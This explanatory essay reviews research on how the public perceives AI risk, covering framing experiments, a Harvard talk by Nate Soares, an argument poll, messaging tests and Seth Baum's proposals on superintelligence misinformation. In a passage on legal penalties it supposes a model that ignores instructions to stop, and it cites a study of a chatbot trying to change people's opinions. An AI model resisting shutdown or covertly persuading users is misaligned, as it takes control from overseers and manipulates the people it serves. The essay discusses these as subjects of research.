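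Critics of AI coverage often object to describing software as thinking, deciding or wanting, because it may lead people to overestimate the software or blame it instead of the company. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* with Americans recruited through Prolific between January and May 2026. They kept the answers of 815 people who passed a reading test.

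Each person answered questions before and after reading seven or eight pages about AI. The researchers had edited the same articles into two versions, with one stating that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do" and the other that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". Half of the articles were about language models and half about systems that recommend films or products.

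The wording made little difference. Hou and colleagues used Bayes factors, which compare how probable the results would be if the wording had no effect with how probable they would be if it had one. Across both technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures, including people's views on losing control of AI and on whether the user, the developer or the AI system was most responsible for harm.

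The result is less clear for language models alone, the technology most relevant to fears about control. The data on these models favoured neither hypothesis on loss of control or on how much responsibility the AI system bears. The study also can't rule out a small effect that builds up over years of reading about machines that "want" things.

A fifth group of 97 people read unedited articles about catastrophic risks, including a comparison between AI and nuclear weapons. Afterwards, they viewed AI's effect on society much less favourably. They also had less confidence that testing could make AI safe, but this finding is weaker. Everyone answered one set of questions about testing before reading and a different set afterwards, and the second set may simply have drawn more doubtful answers. Surprisingly, there was no clear evidence that the articles changed people's views on loss of control,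 such as whether anyone could switch AI off.

### An evening at Harvard

The audience at Harvard's March 2026 event on AI risk was, on average, more worried afterward than before. The physicist Greg Kestin interviewed Nate Soares, president of MIRI and co-author of a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Kestin put questions and counterarguments to him for about 35, and the audience asked questions for 13. About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the same anonymous survey before and after.

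*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the average estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% before the event to 56.9% after it. Twenty-nine people raised their estimates, 6 lowered them and 54 did not change them. Newcomers changed their estimates the most.

| Familiarity with the subject | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
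|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who became less worried were only two people. The researchers also did not ask about familiarity until after the event, when people who had just changed their minds might have been more willing to say they had known little before.

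The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book called *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so their reactions don't show how the public would react. Soares co-wrote the paper about his own talk, and some of the audience may have felt they should give the answer he had argued for. The study also had no control group. Some estimates would have moved even if a similar audience had answered the questions before and after a lecture on black holes, and without knowing how many, we can't tell how much of the change was due to Soares.

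### The argument about music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes an informal poll in which each person estimated the chance that very advanced AI would lead to human extinction or disempowerment, read one of eleven short arguments, and estimated the chance again. Ten were real arguments for concern. The eleventh, a control, was only that AI might contribute a lot to making music.

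In the main round of 500 people, 20% raised their estimates of AI risk, 15% lowered them and 65% didn't change them. The ten real arguments raised the average estimate by about 1.3 percentage points. An eleventh, fake argument about music raised estimates more than two of the real ones did, and people rated it the third most compelling overall. One participant rated an argument four out of five and then cut his estimate from 26% to zero. Much of the change in polls like this must be noise, including some of the change in the expected direction.

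In an early round that listed counterarguments under each argument, 21 people lowered their estimates, 7 raised them and 12 stayed the same, although many said they found the argument fairly compelling. The Harvard audience also heard counterarguments and became more worried, but Soares was there to answer them. A reader of the AI Impacts post suggested printing a response to each counterargument, which would show whether people find the objections persuasive or just react to the last thing they read.

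The argument from expert opinion did worst. Participants read that experts put the chance of extinction at, for example, 5%. Before reading anything, their mean estimate was 24% and the median was 11%, so many learned that experts were less worried than they were. Campaigners who quote such a figure to alarm people could instead reassure them.

### Jobs, children and films

People who accept that AI could cause human extinction may still do nothing about it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) looked for messages that would get people to sign a petition or contact a politician. In October 2025, they showed 1,063 Americans groups of four messages from a set of 18 and asked which were the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about extinction ranked last of the six themes overall, but fourth among people aged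 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues work for organisations that want the public to press for AI regulation, so they had a practical reason to find out which messages work. Their method only ranks messages against one another, so one theme has to come last even if all six would move people to act. The study also didn't observe anyone taking action, such as signing a petition. Their focus groups raised a doubt about the top-ranked theme, because people worried about their jobs tended to think it was up to them to retrain and rarely saw a reason for political action.

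They explain the poor results for messages about extinction by saying that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth and engage less with dangers remote from their own lives. We can't tell from the message test which explanation is right, but a newer study bears on the third. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), participants worked with an AI system to write a story about their own lives under some future policy. Compared with an ordinary short scenario, this made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for cuts to science funding and 0.38 for attacks on satellites. Attitudes to policy moved by 0.16 for science funding and 0.54 for satellites, so similar changes in how close a risk felt came with very different changes in attitude. Neither subject was AI risk, so we can only guess which result a story about losing control of AI would resemble.

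Films also make distant dangers vivid. Trippenbach and colleagues credit *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, with rousing the public, but add that many people then alive had seen cities destroyed in the Second World War. Nobody has lived through a machine takeover like the one in *The Terminator*, and Trippenbach and colleagues suspect that Hollywood makes the idea easier to imagine but harder to take seriously. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* likewise blamed popular culture for polarised views of AI. These are informed opinions, and researchers could measure the effect only by showing such films to some people and not to others.

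### Baum's proposals

In 2018 Seth Baum, who directs a research group on global catastrophes, proposed ways to counter false claims about superintelligence, which are summarised in Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Countering Superintelligence Misinformation*. He thought it better to prevent false claims than to correct them, because psychological research shows that a false claim lingers in memory even after someone accepts a correction. He suggested educating prominent people, damaging the reputations of those who spread misinformation, organising against companies that profit from it, and steering journalists towards constructive debates. He would also use the law in some cases, on the model of the American government's case against the tobacco company Philip Morris.

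To correct misinformation that has already spread, Baum suggests building a consensus among experts and publicising it, warning people in advance about false claims, and explaining in detail why a claim is wrong. He also suggests addressing people's motives for believing it. For instance, a machine that outdoes humans at everything hurts human pride, so he would pair the news with something that affirms people's self-worth. Yampolskiy lists another of Baum's proposals, which is to avoid tying the subject closely to polarising ideas.

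Warning people in advance has the most encouraging evidence. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) describes experiments in which some people read a short warning before talking to a chatbot that tried to change their opinions. The warning made them harder to persuade than a control group that read none. But Baum had in mind false claims about AI, which usually come from other people rather than from a chatbot.

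Publicising expert opinion looks less promising after the AI Impacts poll, though the poll tested only one sentence. The bigger difficulty is that there isn't much consensus. Researchers are split almost evenly over whether the risk of catastrophe is at least 10%. They agree more on narrower points, such as the need for more safety research, and a campaign could honestly cite those.

None of these experiments corrected a specific false belief about AI and then checked whether the correction lasted. Researchers could easily test this by finding people who think a chatbot looks up its answers in a database, giving half of them a short explanation of next-word prediction, and questioning everyone that day and again a month later. They should also ask whether people now check a chatbot's answers more often, since someone can learn the right phrase for a survey without changing how they use chatbots.

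### Who decides what counts as misinformation?

Baum recognizes this problem in a paper reprinted in the collection *AI and the Singularity*. He compares superintelligence with the false claims that vaccines cause autism and that Barack Obama was born abroad. Clear evidence refutes those claims, but nobody can examine a machine that doesn't exist, so he asks for extra caution. Yet he also counts false claims as misinformation when nobody has yet shown them to be false. Superintelligence either will or won't be built, so by his definition one side of that debate is already spreading misinformation, though we don't know which side.

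That broad definition does little harm if the remedy is a better explanation, but it is dangerous if the remedy is a ruined reputation or a lawsuit, because whoever is in charge could punish people for being on the losing side of an open question. Baum's own example shows how easily factual errors mix with opinions. He quotes Steven Pinker as saying that nobody, as far as Pinker knew, had a project to build artificial general intelligence, and that the concept was "barely coherent". The claim about projects was wrong, and anyone could check it, but a reasonable person could hold the opinion that the concept is barely coherent.

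Legal penalties make the most sense for facts that a company knows and the public doesn't. If a developer's tests show that a model ignores instructions to stop and the company tells customers the opposite, a court can compare the test results with the company's claim. It can't make that comparison for a newspaper columnist who says superintelligence is a century away.

### Did the incidents of 2026 change opinion?

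The attack on Hugging Face and the other incidents of 2026 coincided with a small rise in worry, but the polls don't show that the incidents caused it. Nearly all of the growth in pessimism that Quinnipiac recorded had happened by March, four months before the attack.

The share of people who told Reuters/Ipsos that AI is harming society rose three points from August to September, but chance could easily produce a gap of up to 3.8 points if both polls had about 1,277 respondents. August is also a poor baseline because the attack was already public by then.

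News can catch people's attention. Trippenbach and colleagues report that Americans rarely searched online for "AI regulation" until late August 2025, when the press covered the suicides of young people who had confided in chatbots. Three years of warnings from famous scientists had produced no comparable interest. A bereaved family is easier to picture than a break-in at a company that hosts AI models, so the 2026 incidents may have had less effect than their seriousness would suggest.

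If a survey was under way when news of the attack broke, the pollster could compare people interviewed the day before with people interviewed the day after. Otherwise, researchers could reuse the first set of questions from Hou and colleagues, who asked people about losing control of AI before they had read anything and finished their interviews in May, two months before the attack. Asking a similar group those questions now would show whether opinion has changed, but it couldn't separate the effect of the attack from everything else that happened that summer.
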